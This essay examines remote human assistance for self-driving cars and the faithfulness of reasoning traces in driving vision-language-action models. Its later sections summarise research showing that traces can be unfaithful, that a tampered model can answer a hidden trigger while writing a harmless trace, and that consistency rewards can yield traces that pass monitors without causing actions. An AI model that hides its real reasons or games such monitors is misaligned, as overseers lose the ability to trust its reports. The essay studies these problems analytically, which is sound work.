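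None of the seven companies disclosed how often humans step in. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests isn't material because its cars resolve most of them alone. That is a reasonable objection to using the number to measure the cars' autonomy. Judging safety, though, requires knowing how many human answers the cars acted on and what share were wrong, and Waymo's argument is a poor reason to withhold those figures. Its fleet drives over 4 million miles a week. If it acted on one human answer every 100 miles, and one answer in 1,000 was wrong, it would act on about 40 wrong answers a week. Both rates are invented, and the real ones could be far lower or higher.

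### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a case in which a remote operator gave an automated vehicle a wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider, and Texas law requires traffic to stop for a bus showing these signals and to remain stopped.

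An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

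The incident came a month after Waymo notified regulators of a recall over its cars' behaviour around school buses. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a later query into whether the remedy worked. The NTSB published its account in March and does not appear to have issued a finding since, so the reason for the agent's answer is still unknown. Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked an American licence or saw an outdated picture. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain the answer. A normal network delay also seems unlikely to be the cause, since the stop arms were out both when the car stopped and when it left. Investigators haven't reported what was on the agent's screen, and the agent may have had a poor view, misread the question, or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus wasn't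 loading.

The case is awkward for remote assistance because the car had already done the right thing by stopping. Waiting for the bus to leave would have delayed it by perhaps a minute, so under the rule for deferring, a late answer would have done almost no harm. Deferral failed because the human answered in time but gave the wrong answer.

### Whether a car can reject bad advice

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox made the strongest claim, writing that a robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Waymo wrote only that its system "can also reject" suggestions. Markey's office thinks what happened in Austin casts doubt on these assurances. It clearly casts doubt on the stronger one, at least as a claim about the industry, because the Waymo car accepted the answer even though it was able to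 reject it.

The assurance is more convincing for a suggested path than for an answer about what something is or means. The car can check a path against its own sensors, as in Waymo's example of the cyclist. A wrong answer is much harder to catch, because the car asks the question when its own evidence hasn't settled the matter, and it has only that evidence to check the answer against.

A little probability makes this clearer. Let a be the car's own estimate that the bus's signals are active, and r the chance that an agent's answer is right. After the agent answers "No", the car should lower its estimate to

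a × (1 − r) / [a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × r].

This stays above one half only if a is greater than r, meaning that the car's first estimate that the signals are active must be higher than the agent's reliability. Suppose agents are right 98% of the time and the car's first estimate is 70%. After a "No", the estimate falls to about 4.5%, so a car that simply acts on the more likely possibility would drive on.

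But the car shouldn't follow the likelier view, because the two possible mistakes aren't equally bad. Suppose driving past a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting behind one that isn't loading. The car should then go only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 1%. At 4.5% it should stay where it is and perhaps ask somebody else. If a second agent also says "No", and the two judged independently, the estimate falls to about 0.1% and the car can go. (Two agents looking at the same blurred picture are not independent, so the second answer would count for less.)

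Although these numbers are also invented, an answer that keeps a car stopped near children does need less support than one that sends it past them. A company could require two people to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, or have the car wait until its own cameras show the stop arms folded in. Either rule would cause some unnecessary delays, and someone would have to decide how many are acceptable.

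The law makes drivers wait because a child can appear from behind a bus too late for braking to prevent a collision, as one did from behind an SUV in Santa Monica eleven days later. Waymo's car would probably have braked if a child had stepped out, but that is a weak defence of the decision to go.

### Driving from a desk

Tesla's remote staff can change a car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards, and as a last resort take over the driving. According to Tesla's letter, they can take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this allows a car stuck in a bad place to be moved without waiting for an employee or police officer to reach it. This is sensible for stranded cars, since one blocking an ambulance can do harm by standing still.

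The collisions that Tesla has reported to the US regulator, NHTSA, suggest that even slow remote driving is difficult. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three. In July 2025, a remote operator in Austin drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, also in Austin, an operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both times, an employee in the car had asked for help. In May 2026, an operator in Houston was trying to get an empty car out of a dead-end road when it went onto a grassy slope and, according to NHTSA's *Report 13781-15395*, hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. The Houston and January reports list no injuries.

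Motorhead, a critic of Tesla, went through the regulator's data and counted five Tesla crashes involving a remote driver by late November, four of them in 2026 (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026). In at least four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took over. Motorhead found no remote driver in any of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox.

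Crash reports cover only trips that ended in a crash, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision doesn't show how often remote driving fails. Tesla hasn't said how often its operators take over, so the five collisions could come from fifty attempts or fifty thousand. The comparison with Waymo and Zoox is also weaker evidence than it looks, because companies that don't drive remotely can't have remote-driving crashes. Their cars may instead stay stopped in the road for longer.

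The collisions are more useful as evidence of what goes wrong. The operators were not rushing to avoid an accident, but they still drove into things that a person in the driver's seat might well have seen or felt. Waymo has built a narrower tool for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move off the road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo says it has used the tool only in training.

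### Hurried decisions about a drone strike

Remote operators of armed drones may face far graver choices with little time. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether time pressure makes such operators rely too much on a machine's advice. In their study, 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played a drone pilot deciding whether to attack a group of enemies.

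Some scenarios had an obvious answer, because either there were enemies and no civilians nearby, or there was no target worth the danger to civilians and infrastructure. In the moral scenarios, an attack would remove enemies but was likely to harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could expose allied troops. Each participant had 15 seconds to decide in half of the blocks and 4 seconds in the other half. They worked both with and without an AI system, which gave a recommendation after they had read the scenario but before they decided. If they ran out of time, the next scenario began.

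Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly called for it, 2% of those that clearly didn't, and 60% of the moral ones. The researchers report an effect on the attack rate only from the type of scenario, not from the shorter deadline or the AI advice, although both of these slightly lowered how responsible people felt.

The experiment therefore neither shows nor rules out over-reliance, which the researchers had hypothesised. Over-reliance means following advice when it is wrong, and an attack rate can't measure that. If, for example, the AI recommended attacking in 60% of the moral scenarios, participants who always obeyed it would have attacked as often as participants who ignored it and attacked in 60% of cases on their own judgement. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to include plainly mistaken advice and report how often people changed their minds to match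 the AI's recommendations. With only 36 participants, a modest effect would also be easy to miss.

Two earlier experiments that Salatino and colleagues summarise come closer to testing whether people rely too much on automated advice under time pressure. In one, by Tatasciore and Loft, people assigned unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice, and they caught fewer of the system's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. In the other, by Rieger and Manzey, people screened X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds. They agreed with many incorrect recommendations, but time pressure affected their performance whether or not they had an automated aid. Together with the alien-medicine puzzles of Swaroop and colleagues, these experiments make it plausible that people over-rely on automated advice when rushed, but there is little evidence that they do so in life-and-death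 choices.

This is a reason to be cautious about designs like Motional's, in which the car presents a plan for the agent to approve. The agent could instead look at the scene before seeing the car's plan. Even when the car is standing still, the agent may hurry, because companies have their own reasons to want quick answers. Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, and Motional tracks how long its agents take to resolve a request. In Austin, though, the car had stopped as a precaution, and the agent overrode it rather than deferring to it.

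### Decisions that can wait for an answer

In the opening case, the car reaches the pedestrian in less than 0.9 seconds. Sending a picture to one of Waymo's American centres and getting a reply would take 0.3 seconds. An agent who was free would have under 0.6 seconds to see two people, weigh the danger to each and press a button, and the car would then have no room left to brake. Waymo wrote to Markey that its requests aren't meant for avoiding collisions in real time, and Zoox wrote to him that its staff don't have to respond in time to prevent a collision. Tesla's operators couldn't take control of a car at that speed.

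A decision can usually wait if the car can stop safely before it has to choose. A car travelling at a steady 50 km/h reaches an unclear situation 100 metres ahead in 7.2 seconds. If it brakes very gently, at 1 metre per second squared, it stops just short of it after almost 14 seconds, and can then wait as long as the drivers behind will tolerate. Decisions about whether to pass a school bus or drive through an accident scene are of this kind. Both actions put other people at risk to save time, and there is usually time to ask more than one person.

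Stopping to wait for an operator isn't always suitable, especially in the lane of a fast road. Aurora's trucks therefore make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds. Waymo's cars pull over after a collision whether or not a human confirms. Pulling over is a good default on a motorway, but the Cruise crash suggests that in slow traffic a car should stay still after a collision until a person has checked that nobody is underneath.

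## How a system can explain its decision, and whether the explanation is true

How much anyone can explain about a car's decision depends on when they are asked. A remote operator wants to know the reason before approving the car's plan, a passenger wants to know when hard braking throws them forward, and an investigator wants to know afterwards, at the scene.

### Before, during and after the emergency

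Before a journey, a company can explain only its policy, since nobody knows yet who will be in the road. For the opening case, with the pedestrian and the cyclist, it could publish this:

> If the car cannot avoid every collision, it brakes as hard as it can. It leaves its lane only if that lowers the total risk of serious injury to everyone it has detected. It counts each person's injury equally, whatever their age.

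This is a justification, meaning an explanation that also names the norm or value the action serves.

During the event there is less than 0.9 seconds, too little for even a short spoken warning. The car could sound its horn, which might help the pedestrian, and show a short message on its screen:

> Braking: pedestrian ahead.

In a crash, the passenger will probably read the car's explanation after the impact, but slower events leave time to explain. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (Tanevska, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that slows to 20 km/h on an empty street because of a school still hidden behind trees. The message "School ahead" would explain this in time to be useful. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) reports interviews with 18 Chinese robotaxi users, who described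 gaps in transparency and wanted, among other things, feedback that explains what the car is doing.

Afterwards, the company can give a full account:

> The car was travelling at 50 km/h when it detected a pedestrian 12 metres ahead. It began to brake 0.2 seconds later and hit the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. It stayed in its lane because swerving would have put a cyclist at greater risk. If the cyclist had not been there, it would have swerved. It counted both people's injuries equally, as the published policy requires.

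Sensor records can confirm the speeds and times. The claims about the cyclist are harder to confirm because they are about what caused the car to stay in its lane, and they are true only if the cyclist affected the software's decision in the way claimed.

### Explanations from a planner's own scores

A planner that scores every path, like the one from Munich, can explain its decision with the same numbers that it used to make it. The software saves the candidate paths, the risk to each person and the weights. To explain the choice, it finds the best path that it rejected and reports what made that path worse. These risks for the opening case are invented:

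| Path | Risk to pedestrian | Risk to cyclist | Total | Total without the cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Brake and swerve partly | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Brake and swerve fully | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The car brakes in its lane because that path has the lowest total risk. The partial swerve, which ranks second, would reduce the pedestrian's risk by 0.05 but raise the cyclist's by 0.08.

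The last column gives a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have happened if something had been different. When engineers remove the cyclist from the data and run the planner again, it chooses the full swerve. They can also change a value judgment instead of a fact. If the cyclist's injury had counted for less than about five eighths of the pedestrian's, the car would have swerved at least partly. A critic could use this to see how much the outcome depended on counting the two injuries equally.

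A counterfactual also has to specify how long the cyclist is absent, because different reasonable choices can give different answers. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) treats an object as a cause if removing it from the previous two seconds would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. If the cyclist had been absent for those two seconds, the car might already have been farther from the parked vehicles, and the pedestrian might have been in less danger from the start. Removing the cyclist only at the moment of choice isolates the decision not to swerve.

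An explanation taken from the scores is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the action, but it can still be wrong about what happened on the street. The Cruise robotaxi could have faithfully reported that it pulled over because its system had registered a side collision. The system was wrong about the collision, but the report would have been useful because it would have led investigators straight to the fault. The scores also show that the planner used a prediction that the pedestrian would keep walking, but there may be no explanation of why the neural network predicted this.

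### Accounts written after the fact

A separate model can also look at a recording and write a plausible reason for what the car did. This works for any car, even one whose planner keeps no scores. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 2 Super can do this to label video clips for training other models. By default, it receives the path that the car went on to take. If the recording lacks that path, the model can predict one and write a reason for it as if the car had taken it.

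On an internal test, these labels scored 0.652 for similarity to experts' labels, against 0.450 for a general-purpose model's. That makes them useful as training data, but not good evidence of why a car made a particular decision. Suppose one car brakes in its lane because it has compared the risks in the table, and another because its only rule is to brake in its lane. Both take the same path, so the labeller would probably give both the same explanation. An explanation that mentioned the cyclist would be wrong about the second car, which would have stayed in its lane even if the cyclist hadn't been there.

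### Driving models that write a reason first

Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in images and text and produce movements. They also write a reasoning trace, which is the model's stated reasoning, before or alongside an action. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one of the best known. This model converts recent camera images and the car's own motion into a form that a language model can process. The language model writes a short reason, for example that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is crossing. Another component then starts with random values for steering and acceleration and refines them in a few steps into a path for about the next six seconds.

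NVIDIA trained the model to write reasons using 700,000 video clips, each labelled with a driving decision and its causes. The model writes the reason before it produces the path, but the reason may not affect the path. The component that produces the path also uses the processed images, so it can find a path without relying on the text.

NVIDIA has since released Alpamayo 1.5 and then Alpamayo 2 Super, whose launch Awan (2026) reported on 1 June in *Nvidia launches Alpamayo 2 Super for reasoning-based autonomous driving*. Alpamayo 2 Super was the newest model on NVIDIA's *LLM Info* page in August 2026. It has 34 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), over three times as many as its predecessor, and can use seven cameras. NVIDIA promotes the model's decisions as "inspectable", but intends it to run in the cloud, where companies can use it to train smaller models for their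 cars. If a company asked the large model to explain what a small one had done, the explanation would be another account written after the fact.

### What the trace costs in time

*Alpamayo-R1* reports that, on a powerful graphics card, the model takes 99 milliseconds to produce a path with a trace and 29 milliseconds without one. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1 metre in the extra 70 milliseconds. If the car in the opening case wrote its trace before braking, it would hit the pedestrian at about 28 km/h instead of 24.

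The model takes too long for emergencies on slower hardware. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed the public version on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine for AI development. It took about 4 seconds to produce one path, and a car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres in that time. The trace alone took 1 to 2 seconds, though it was only 11 to 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). A company that quotes the 99-millisecond figure therefore needs to show that its cars carry hardware comparable to that used to measure it.

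Short traces save time but leave things out. Twenty tokens are enough to mention the pedestrian, but hardly enough to add the cyclist, the two risks and the rule for weighing them. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes long written reasoning as too slow for real-time driving, so a trace that fits the available time will probably omit most of the moral reasoning.

### Testing whether the reason affects the path

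The most direct test is to change the model's written reasoning and see whether the car's path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. They kept the images the same, rewrote the model's reasoning trace (for example, from nudging left to nudging right) and measured how far the path moved. Because any rewording can affect a model's output, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. For comparison, they also blanked out the camera images.

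Rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres more than paraphrasing it did. That difference was 19% of the shift from blanking the cameras, and the largest in any of the models. In two others, AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Deleting the trace or replacing it with dots had about 16% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while changing its content had about 3%.

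Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace changed its path hardly any more than paraphrasing the trace did. I think this is because the trace usually agrees with the path the model would have chosen from the images alone. A contradictory trace can still pull the car off that path.

A trace can also match the path without causing it. When AutoVLA's trace specified left or right, the path went that way in 187 of 202 cases, even though rewriting the trace barely affected the path. Both may follow from the images and driving instructions the model receives. For Alpamayo 1.5, the path matched the stated side in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance.

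That last figure probably makes Alpamayo look worse than it is. Manalu and colleagues judged left or right by where the path ended, so a car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend could count as going right. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) point out in *Drive the Thoughts* that a bend can look like a lane change in raw coordinates. They labelled 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's traces by hand and found a third unreliable, mostly because they described something the images didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead that was in fact in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable traces, 74 matched the path.

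Only about half of the 150 traces gave a sound reason that the car then followed. Yu and colleagues chose their scenes for variety, so this isn't the rate in everyday driving. The traces were least reliable where another road user's movements mattered. Of the 75 traces about keeping to the lane, 61 were reliable, compared with 16 of 42 about changing lanes and 3 of 8 about yielding.

A mismatch between the trace and the car's path can warn of danger. Among the reliable traces, 27% of the paths that didn't match were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that did. A monitor could compare the trace with the path before the car moves and switch to a simpler planner if they disagree. It would miss some dangers, since two of the nine unsafe paths matched their traces. The automated monitors that Yu and colleagues built also raised many false alarms.

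Other results conflict on how strongly the text affects the path. Yu and colleagues cite a set of tests, VLADriveBench, which found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning affects its actions and ORION's does not. But when Chembu and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons in a single scene, its path stayed the same. A modest average effect that disappears in some scenes would fit all of these findings.

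Another way to get an explanation is to ask the model what it would have done if the scene had been different. Chembu and colleagues put 7,285 questions about causes, many of this kind, to 13 models. The best model got 70.6% right, compared with 45.8% for guessing, and the models that answered well were not the ones that predicted paths well. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a link, but engineers who want a counterfactual should rerun the software with the cyclist removed rather than ask it what it would have done.

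### Findings from language models

Researchers first noticed this problem in language models. In one common test, they add a cue to a question, such as a hint at the answer. If the cue changes the model's answer, they check whether the trace mentions it. Work from 2025 found that models often leave the cue out. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) also cites evidence of unfaithful traces in ordinary use, without planted cues. Yu and colleagues found that a model someone has tampered with can respond to a hidden trigger while writing a harmless-looking trace.

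The general warning also applies to driving models, and their design makes it stronger. A language model writes its answer as a continuation of its reasoning, while a model like Alpamayo generates the path with a separate component that has its own access to the camera data. The weak effect of rewritten text fits that design.

It is less clear whether the traces from driving models also omit what influenced the decision. Manalu and colleagues erased the object cited in a trace from the images and ran the model again. Reassuringly, the object no longer appeared in the new traces, but the path didn't always match the new reason. This test covers only objects named in the original trace. To find an omitted influence, researchers would have to erase something the trace left out, such as a cyclist, and see whether the path changed. None of these driving studies tested for deliberate tampering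 either.

Explanations are easier to check in driving than in conversation because a vehicle's path is easy to measure. If a reasoning trace includes a plan to yield but the planned speed doesn't fall, a monitor can detect the contradiction before anybody gets hurt.

### Training the trace and the path to agree

The models in these studies may not have been trained hard enough to act on their stated reasons. *Alpamayo-R1* supports this explanation. After the model learned from labelled examples, its traces and paths scored 0.62 out of 1 for consistency. Rewarding it only for well-written reasons raised its reasoning grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 but lowered consistency to 0.53. When NVIDIA also rewarded agreement between trace and path, consistency rose to 0.85 and the reasoning grade stayed at 4.5. The average error in the path fell from 2.12 to 1.92 metres.

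The fall to 0.53 shows the risk of judging explanations by how good they sound. NVIDIA's own results for Alpamayo 2 Super show a similar risk. The model scored 0.433 on a test of driving reasoning, while GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model that wasn't planning the car's path, scored 0.502.

Foutter and colleagues trained a second model as a critic. It checks whether the reasoning trace fits the scene, whether each step follows from the one before, and whether the path carries out the stated decision. On held-out drives in Germany, 61.4% of outputs passed every check, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only to produce accurate paths. The average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres instead of 4.17.

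They then used an image generator to add sudden hazards to 66 scenes. In one, a cyclist appears in the road, and Alpamayo 1.5 writes that it will yield but steers without slowing down. The model trained with the critic brakes. Across all the scenes, however, the critic-trained model recognised the hazard and responded for that reason in only 7.6%, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The difference is about two scenes, and none of the models had trained on generated images, so this is weak evidence of better driving in emergencies.

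Foutter and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limit: a reward for agreement can teach a model to choose its path from the images and then write a trace to match. Such a trace would pass every consistency check without having caused the path. Only tests that change the text can rule this out, and their results suggest that training helps somewhat. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 lacks the reward-based training that Alpamayo 1.5 received. Alpamayo-R1's path responded strongly to only one of three ways of changing the decision in the text, while Alpamayo 1.5's responded to all three. But the stated direction matched the path no better with the extra training, in 71 of 155 cases compared with 59 of 121 without it.

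### Whether reasoning improves the decision

A trace could be worth having even if it explained little, if writing it made the car drive better. In difficult scenes, *Alpamayo-R1* reports an average path error of 0.868 metres for a model trained to write reasons and 0.994 metres for one trained on paths alone. A model that wrote only a brief label for each manoeuvre showed about half of this gain. In 75 simulated scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. The share with close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, which is well within the margin of error.

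Much of the benefit may come from the training. Learning to name the causes of a decision could teach a model to notice pedestrians and traffic lights, whether or not it writes anything during the drive. Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo models before and after reward-based training and found that paths often improved while the traces stayed the same or got worse. Jeon and colleagues had the model write one trace for six candidate paths instead of six. This change and faster path generation together cut the delay from 13.3 to 4.1 seconds, and sharing the trace hardly affected path quality. If writing the trace adds little to the decision, a company could train its model on reasons and skip the writing when time is short.

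In the opening case, the car should brake before it writes anything. A fast planner can start braking while a slower reasoning model works out what to do after the impact, such as whether to pull over. The company could not then present that model's trace as the reason for braking, because the car started braking before the model wrote it.

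## What each response does to trust

Companies explain their self-driving cars' decisions partly because they hope people will trust the cars more. More trust helps only if the cars deserve it, and people who say they trust a car may still reach for the wheel. Researchers therefore have to separate what people say about a machine from what they do with it, and compare both with how well the machine performs.

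### Stated trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Stated trust is the trust people report to a researcher, usually by rating statements such as "The AV is reliable" from 1 to 7, though some studies ask only a question or two. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, had 633 people read about a repairman, a robot or an AI system that had to decide whether to divert a runaway mine train towards one worker to save four. They then asked how much people would trust the decision-maker at work, and how comfortable they would feel relying on it in a dangerous task. The answers correlated with ratings of the decision-maker's intelligence and popularity, so all four formed a single scale of approval. A trust rating given after a moral story may therefore show whether people like the machine rather than whether they expect it to work reliably.

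Reliance is behaviour, such as giving a machine a task or letting its decision stand. Liehner, Brauner and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents*, point out that people may say they trust a technology and then act differently, or give answers that make them look good. Reliance is also an imperfect measure of trust, because a passenger who never presses the stop button may trust the car or may not have noticed the button.

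To test whether people's trust matches a system's reliability, researchers have to vary that reliability and see whether people's reliance changes with it. Liehner and colleagues had 43 people decide, over 108 rounds, whether to give a transport task to an automated vehicle or do it manually. People delegated 27% of tasks when the vehicle's success record was 60%, 45% when it was 80%, and 89% when it was 100%.

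Reliance moved in the right direction, but the right amount depends on how well a person would do by hand. Someone who would succeed 70% of the time should never delegate to the vehicle that succeeds 60% of the time and should always delegate to the one that succeeds 80% of the time. By that standard, people relied too much on the worse vehicle and too little on the better one.

Researchers can also count how often people go along with a machine that is wrong and how often they overrule one that is right. A design that improves calibration reduces at least one of these mistakes without increasing the other. If a design only makes people more trusting, they wrongly overrule the machine less often but accept more of its errors.

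### When the machine acts at once

People judge the same crash manoeuvre more harshly when software carries it out. Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023), in *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, described accidents that would kill either the person in the car or one, two or five pedestrians. In the first experiment, 360 people read about either a human driver or a self-driving car. Both groups found an action more justifiable the more lives it spared, but the group that read about the self-driving car found every action less justifiable than the other group did.

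The researchers also tested for exceptions, such as whether people admire a driver who dies to save others more than a car that sacrifices its passenger. The first experiment slightly supported such exceptions, but the second did not confirm them.

In the second experiment, some people read a story that named the car Alina and described it as if it had thoughts. This narrowed the gap between car and driver but didn't close it. The name and description don't change how the car drives, so a manufacturer could use them to gain approval without making anybody safer.

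The double standard is less uniform for rescue robots. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies with 3,752 participants, not counting a web survey of about 19,000 people. In the basic story, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into cold water. A human or robot lifeguard has time to rescue either the fisherman or the other two.

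In the first study, approval of the robot was 1.01 points higher on a 7-point scale when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the drunk pair. For the human lifeguard, the difference was only 0.31 points, too small to distinguish from chance. People may have held the robot to a stricter rule about innocence, or may have been more willing to excuse a human who broke it. When all the victims were equally innocent or equally to blame, people preferred the robot to save the larger number.

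Across the studies, the gap between robot and human was widest for whichever decision people thought was worst. A planner that minimises total risk would rescue the drunk pair, correctly following its rule but choosing the action that people held most strongly against a robot.

Making the robot more human-like didn't help, although it had with Alina. People judged a human-looking android that saved the drunk pair more harshly, whether or not the story gave it human-like intelligence. They judged a floating drone more harshly only when the story described it as intelligent. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason for the different results, but a manufacturer can't count on human-like features to win approval.

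These experiments measured moral approval, but a person who disapproves of a robot's decision can still choose to ride in a robotaxi. Bigman and Gray's 2018 studies come closer to measuring whether people want machines to make moral decisions at all. According to Sundvall and colleagues' summary, people generally considered robots less appropriate than humans for making moral decisions, whatever the decision or its outcome. Bigman and Gray attributed this partly to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel.

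Later work suggests that the aversion depends on the decision. Sundvall and colleagues describe a study in which people judged human and robot nurses who either forced medication on a patient or refused to. People judged the robot more harshly than the human for using force, but at least as favourably for refusing. *Good Robots, Bad Robots*, which combined an online survey with a smaller live experiment, suggests that judgements of a moral act may not depend on whether a human or a robot performs it.

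The delegation experiment by Liehner and colleagues tested something similar through behaviour. People delegated 73% of tasks when an accident could damage only other people's property, but 36% when it could injure somebody. The published averages suggest that, with a vehicle that had never failed, people delegated about 97% of the tasks that couldn't hurt anyone and 82% of those that could. With the less reliable vehicles, they delegated about 54% and 18%.

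Much of the reluctance therefore looks like a response to the vehicle's mistakes, although a gap of 15 percentage points remained even when the vehicle had a perfect record. Some caution makes sense when people can get hurt, but higher stakes are a reason to choose the safer option, which is not always the human. People took about 4 seconds to decide, so the experiment is a better model of choosing a vehicle before a trip than of an emergency.

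Speed may also affect how people judge the decision-maker. In 2013, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro found that people thought better of someone who made a good moral choice quickly than of someone who hesitated first, and worse of someone who made a bad choice quickly. People took a quick choice as a sign that the person felt no conflict. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans compared humans with algorithms in 2020, using predictions rather than moral choices. People considered slow predictions less accurate when they came from an algorithm, but not when they came from a human.

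A person's hesitation may reveal doubt, but a car's planner takes about as long to choose a good path as a bad one, so its speed isn't a sign of good character. The result for algorithms also suggests that a car that stops beside a school bus and waits for advice might seem less capable than one that drives straight past, although stopping is the better decision.

### When a human holds control

People seem to trust a human driver more than an automated car in the same situation. *When Three Share the Ride*, a 2026 virtual-reality study, put 36 people into a simulated car in groups of three. Each group took four ten-minute rides, two with one of the three driving and two with the car driving itself. In each pair, one ride included an ordinary motorway exit, and the other included a roadblock and an overturned car.

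Passengers held down a button whenever they lost trust in whoever was driving, and filled in a questionnaire after each ride. The table shows the average share of time they held the button, converted into seconds.

| Ride | Stated trust (1–7) | Time holding the button |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver, high urgency | 4.67 | 7 s |
| Human driver, low urgency | 4.54 | 9 s |
| Automated car, high urgency | 4.10 | 15 s |
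| Automated car, low urgency | 3.71 | 33 s |

Passengers reported higher trust with a human driver, averaged over both levels of urgency. Among the individual rides, though, only the highest and lowest questionnaire scores differed by more than chance could easily explain. The button gave a clearer result. Passengers held it longer on the calm automated ride than on any other.

People trusted the automated car least when nothing dangerous happened, possibly because they could not tell why it moved as it did. In their conversations, eight of the 12 groups mentioned missing or unclear signals, such as indicators, and eight were unsure about the route. Passengers can see why a car swerves around a roadblock, but a strange movement on an empty exit has no obvious cause. If this is the reason, a short explanation might increase trust more in ordinary driving than in an emergency.

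The human drivers were also volunteers in an unfamiliar simulator. The study didn't compare their driving with the car's, so it can't show whether they deserved the extra trust. Nobody handed over control during a ride, and the results therefore concern who drives rather than how people react to a takeover request.

Avgousti's 2025 master's thesis from Delft, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, studied a weaker form of control, buttons that passengers could use but didn't have to. Thirty-six people took three simulated rides in a fully automated car. On the first, they had no control and no explanations. On the second, they had one button to tell the car about a problem and another to intervene. On the third, they kept the buttons and also received explanations, which half of them heard and half read.

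Thirty-two of the 36 participants ranked the third ride as the most comfortable. One said that the option to intervene "gave me peace of mind". But 12 preferred the first ride to the second, which had buttons but no explanations. Some were unsure when to press the buttons or whether pressing them would change anything.

The 17 people who viewed the buttons positively had an average trust score of 5.03 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for the rest. The thesis reports that the buttons increased trust among those 17, but everyone had the buttons on the ride they rated, so no trust score came from a ride without them. People who are comfortable with automation may be more inclined both to like a car's controls and to trust the car, and in the study such comfort went with higher trust. A fair test would give the buttons to half the participants at random.

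Trust was only 0.25 points higher with voice than with text, but with so few people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 points in favour of text to 0.88 in favour of voice.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes an experiment in which robots either corrected their own mistakes at once, waited for the user's approval first, or did nothing. The robots that acted at once restored the most trust. This fits the Delft participants' comments, since people can value an optional button and still dislike a machine that won't move until they press it. But people usually agree on how to correct a mistake, and they may be less pleased with a robot that settles a moral question without asking them.

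### What to explain, and when

Early experiments on explanations in cars looked at their content and timing. In 2015, Koo and colleagues tested a simulated car that braked automatically. It gave the driver a message about what it was doing ("The car is braking"), why it was doing so ("Obstacle ahead"), or both. Drivers preferred to hear only the reason, and they drove worst when they heard only about the action. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

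Körber and colleagues (2018) explained takeover requests to drivers after each request had happened. Drivers felt they understood the system better but did not trust it more. Du and colleagues (2019) compared four versions of a simulated ride in a study of 32 people. The car gave no explanation, explained before acting, explained after acting, or explained and then let the driver approve or reject the action. Trust was higher when the explanation came before the action.

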